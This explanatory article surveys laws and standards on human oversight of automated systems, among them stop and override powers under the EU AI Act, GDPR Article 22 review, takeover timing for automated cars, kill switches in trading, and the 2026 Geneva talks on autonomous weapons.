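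The result changes if stopping is dangerous. A tank containing a heat-producing chemical reaction may need active cooling after a shutdown, and a patient on a ventilator cannot wait for a repair. The fallback state must be reachable without the failed equipment and remain safe until the repair is finished.

A plant that gives up full manual operation can still keep a few people able to teach it. In the logistic example, a plant that kept 10% of its skill would take 8.8 months to get back to 90%, compared with 13.6 months if it had kept only 1%.

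## What do laws and standards require?

A plant's owner can weigh the cost of a manual crew against the cost of lost product, but for many automated systems, what human intervention is required is partly set by law, and the requirements differ from one rule to another.

| Demand | Main example | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A power to stop | EU trading rules | In force since 2018 |
| A power to overrule | EU AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from December 2027 |
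| Time to take over | UN Regulation No. 157 on automated cars | In force since 2021 |
| A fallback state | The same UN regulation | In force since 2021 |
| A remedy afterwards | GDPR, Article 22 | In force since 2018 |

A rule may require only that a control exists, which an inspector can check by looking for it, or it may require evidence that people can use the control in time and with the intended result, which requires testing.

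### Stop buttons and the EU AI Act

European law has long required emergency stops on machinery. The Machinery Directive of 2006, which a new regulation replaces on 20 January 2027, requires an emergency stop to halt a dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating further risks. The directive exempts machines on which a stop device would not lessen the risk, for instance because it would not shorten the stopping time. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, allows an emergency stop either to cut the power at once or to bring the machine to a controlled halt and then cut the power.

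Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies a similar idea to "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses borrowers. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
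- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output; and
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The article does not require the consequences of an output to be reversible. An employer may be able to overrule a rejection while the vacancy is open, but not after someone else has taken the job.

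Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The obligations were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July according to the law firm Cooley, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit. For AI safety components in products covered by other EU safety laws, Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives 2 August 2028. The delay is meant to give time to prepare technical standards.

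The act says little about how to prove that oversight works, so those standards matter. Providers must test their systems against measures chosen beforehand and assess the oversight arrangements in their technical documentation. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. However, most providers of Annex III systems assess their own compliance, and Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch. A provider that planted known errors in the reviewers' work, as Neely recommends, would have much better evidence that oversight works than one that supplied only an override button and a training course. Article 14 does not require such a test, though the standards could.

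### Decisions about people

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented to it, or a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can still give their view, contest the decision, and demand that a human intervene.

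Under guidelines from the European data protection authorities, which their joint board endorsed in 2018, an organisation cannot escape the article just by having an employee click "approve". A decision still counts as solely automated if someone routinely applies the machine's result without any real influence on it. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In March 2025, the Dutch authority opened a consultation on more detailed draft guidance covering the reviewer, the technology, the work process and the organisation's governance. In it, the authority warns that time pressure or an unclear interface can make the human role symbolic.

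Courts have also looked at what human reviewers actually do. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the cases of drivers whom Uber had removed from its app after software flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their contribution little more than symbolic. That December, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

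This standard is practical, but the evidence tends to emerge only after a complaint. Under the 2018 guidelines, organisations should record how much humans are involved and at what stage, but the guidelines contain no instruction to measure whether reviewers catch mistakes. Even a record of overrulings can mislead. Suppose a lender's reviewer sees 200 automated refusals a day and overturns none. The software may be very good, or the reviewer may be confirming refusals without checking them. The lender can find out which only by having someone else re-examine a sample.

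Article 22's right to demand a human review covers only solely automated decisions, so an applicant loses it once a reviewer has a real role in the decision. The applicant then relies heavily on that first reviewer having done the job well.

Britain rewrote the article for its own law in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which treats a decision as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement". The Act permits more such decisions than the EU does, provided that people can obtain human intervention and contest the result. UK Parliament's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* describes a later inquiry by the Joint Committee on Human Rights into what further regulation might be necessary. The committee reported in September 2026. Parliamentarians called for a dedicated AI bill that month, but the government has indicated that international principles should come first.

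On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", which is currently only a proposal and not binding. The Prime Minister's Office says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. These checks could provide evidence that a control works, if governments agreed on what to check.

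### Time to take over a car

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep their lane and speed without the driver's constant supervision, is much more exact. It originally applied at speeds up to 60 km/h, and since 2023 it has allowed up to 130 km/h. When the car can no longer drive itself, the regulation prescribes a sequence of steps.

1. The car issues a "transition demand", a request to take over, and makes its warnings stronger within four seconds.
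2. If the driver takes control, the automation switches off.
3. If the driver does not respond, the car carries out a "minimum risk manoeuvre", in which it turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop. It may start this no sooner than ten seconds after the request, unless the car or the system has a severe fault.

If the car can foresee the problem, such as the end of a motorway, it must ask the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop in time if nobody responds. At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the usual maximum for this manoeuvre, takes another 163 metres. The request must therefore come at least 524 metres before the end of the motorway.

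Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time in experiments, and the manoeuvre protects drivers who never respond. The regulation also requires the manufacturer to demonstrate the system to an independent technical service, which audits the design and tests the car. But these tests mainly assess the car, and no rule sets what share of ordinary drivers must resume control without a near miss. Under the regulation, a driver who responds after two seconds and then brakes badly has still taken over. The regulation also accepts a stop in the lane as a fallback, which can be a poor one, as the stalled cars in San Francisco showed.

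A driverless vehicle can't hand control to a driver, so its fallback state has to work every time. The EU has had approval rules for small series of fully automated vehicles since 2022. In January 2026, a UN working group agreed on a draft regulation for automated driving systems in general, including driverless ones, and sent it for a vote in June. Governments have about six months to object to a new UN vehicle regulation, so one adopted in June could not take effect before early 2027. The draft would require manufacturers to present a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence, and to keep reporting on how the vehicles perform in service. That would come closer than Regulation No. 157 to requiring proof from real operation.

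### Halting and cancelling trades

EU rules require trading firms that use algorithms to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately. An automatic limit must also disable a trading system after a set number of repeated executions, and only a designated member of staff may switch it back on. Firms must monitor their trading in real time, and alerts must appear within five seconds of the event that triggers them.

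At the rate of Knight Capital's faulty system, a firm could make about 7,500 unwanted trades in the five seconds allowed for an alert. Cancelling unexecuted orders would not undo those trades, and the firm would still own whatever it had bought. EU law therefore also requires exchanges to be able to halt trading after a sharp price movement and, in exceptional cases, to cancel completed transactions.

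The EU rules require relatively strong evidence. Every year, a firm must assess and validate its trading systems and controls, and test them with twice the highest number of messages it handled in the previous six months. But a stress test mostly examines the software, and does not show that the person on duty would recognise a fault and decide to cancel the orders, which Knight's staff failed to do.

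American rules rely more on automatic limits. If a share's price stays at the edge of its permitted range for 15 seconds, trading in it pauses for five minutes. All share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%, except late in the day. A 20% fall stops trading until the next day. These pauses are long enough for people to look into the cause, unlike the five-second pause in the 2010 flash crash.

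A federal rule requires brokers with direct access to US markets to block orders that exceed preset credit limits or appear erroneous. Brokers must review these controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify them. The rule does not explicitly require a kill switch. The futures regulator, the CFTC, proposed requiring one in 2015 but withdrew the proposal in 2020 in favour of general principles. Having to certify the controls gives the chief executive a reason to ask whether they work, but a certificate is weaker evidence than a test.

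### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The EU AI Act does not cover military systems. The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. The Pentagon last revised this directive in January 2023, and an order in 2026 called for changing it. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It can be enough for people to decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, without approving each shot.

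The 2023 text requires tests showing that the weapon works under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for further input. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, the military must test it again. People must be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways.

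The directive requires training and an interface that trained operators can readily understand. But it does not define "appropriate" or provide a way to measure whether an operator under fire can exercise judgment. Senior officials must approve new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review when there is an urgent military need. The directive does not cover some systems, including cyber weapons, mines and unarmed platforms.

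On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive. The revision was due by 3 September and was supposed to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) warned about any revision that compresses testing or limits commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Compressing testing could remove much of the evidence that human judgment has any effect, even if the revision kept every word about that judgment.

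Congress may write some of the wording into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into its draft of the 2027 defence bill. Enacting the phrase would make the standard harder for a president to withdraw but would not make it clearer.

### The Geneva talks of 2026

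There is still no treaty on autonomous weapons. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and booby traps, had asked a group of government experts to draft the elements of a possible agreement. A draft from December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), listed measures that states should take, including limiting how long, where and how often a weapon could attack on its own, testing it in realistic simulations, and counteracting automation bias. States should also ensure that people could deactivate the weapon in good time "and/or" that it could destroy or disable itself. Under that wording, a weapon with a self-destruct mechanism would have been acceptable even if people could not stop it.

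By the following summer, the draft called for testing in realistic and variable operational environments. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to keep this requirement because it was essential to meaningful human control.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, but only after deleting many of the safeguards. Hankyoreh 21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean news magazine, compares it with the June draft. The final report no longer contains

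- the requirement that a weapon's operation be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable;
- the ban on using a weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires;
- the limit on the number of attacks it may carry out by itself;
- the rule that only a person may make or approve substantial changes to its targets or mission; and
- the legal review of later modifications that affect how it finds and attacks targets.

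Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as "traceable" and "explainable" were unclear. A representative of the University of Nottingham answered with definitions. Traceability, for instance, would mean recording and keeping the weapon's inputs, outputs and actions, and being able to reconstruct them. Turkey argued that absolute predictability was unrealistic for systems that learn, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for that. The United States opposed the ban on unpredictable effects, arguing that it duplicated another provision. If it does, deleting the ban changes little. Removing traceability would matter more, because without records nobody can check afterwards whether an operator's attempt to intervene had any effect.

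The report still requires "control and human judgement". The June draft had "human judgement and control", and Portugal and Pakistan were among the states that wanted to keep that order, since the new one leaves room to argue that the control need not be human. Pakistan had explained a year earlier that judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, while control is the ability to act on that decision, for example by stopping an attack that has begun.

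States also disagree about what the remaining words mean. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, Turkey stated for the record that the words do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that Russia said at a preparatory meeting the following week that each state should decide on the forms and methods of control. Austria regretted the deletions but considered the report a solid basis for negotiating a treaty.

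Even the definition of an autonomous weapon could make testing harder. The report describes one as a combination of weapons and other components "operating together". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that the sensor that finds a target and the computer that confirms it may change from one attack to the next, so it may not be possible to say in advance which combination forms the weapon. A military could test an operator's stop command on one combination and then use another.

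When the parties met again in Geneva in November, seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiations on binding rules, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to them. But the convention works by consensus, and Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked the proposal. On 21 November, the conference instead gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument, without deciding whether it will be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that a UN official called this a "significant achievement" and a campaigner called it "pushing the can down the road".

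The existing law of war still applies. States that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review whether a new weapon would be unlawful. A thorough review would include trials of the operator's controls, but the protocol does not prescribe a method of review.

### When a required human takes the blame

A rule that puts a person in charge may do harm if that person cannot act. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such operators to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver, except that the operators protect the system and its makers by absorbing the blame. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and argues that people often cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. The requirement then makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and shifts responsibility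 from the agency that chose it to the official who oversees it.

A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 both supports this argument and complicates it. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was crossing the road with a bicycle. The safety operator, who had been looking at a phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. Prosecutors did not charge the company. Federal investigators blamed the operator's inattention, but also Uber's poor supervision of its operators and its failure to guard against complacency. People perform the safety operator's role badly, but the investigators found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash.

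One reply is that dropping the human role would not make anyone else responsible, and would remove a person who might catch some errors. Lawmakers can keep the role and put the liability elsewhere. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, most of which has yet to take effect, a person in a self-driving car generally cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. The company behind the system is responsible for that. The protection continues during the time the car allows for a takeover, so the length of that time helps determine who is to blame. For products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, a new EU directive makes manufacturers liable for injury and property damage from defective software, without proof of fault. It does not cover an unfair refusal of a loan.

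This reply rebuts the claim that a compulsory human role must shift blame unfairly. But it does not show that the person can do the job, and moving the liability afterwards does not help the victim of an error that nobody could have caught. Green's own proposal deals more directly with whether the person can do the job. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and present evidence that the planned human oversight works. If trials showed that officials missed most of the errors, the agency could no longer cite their presence as a safeguard.
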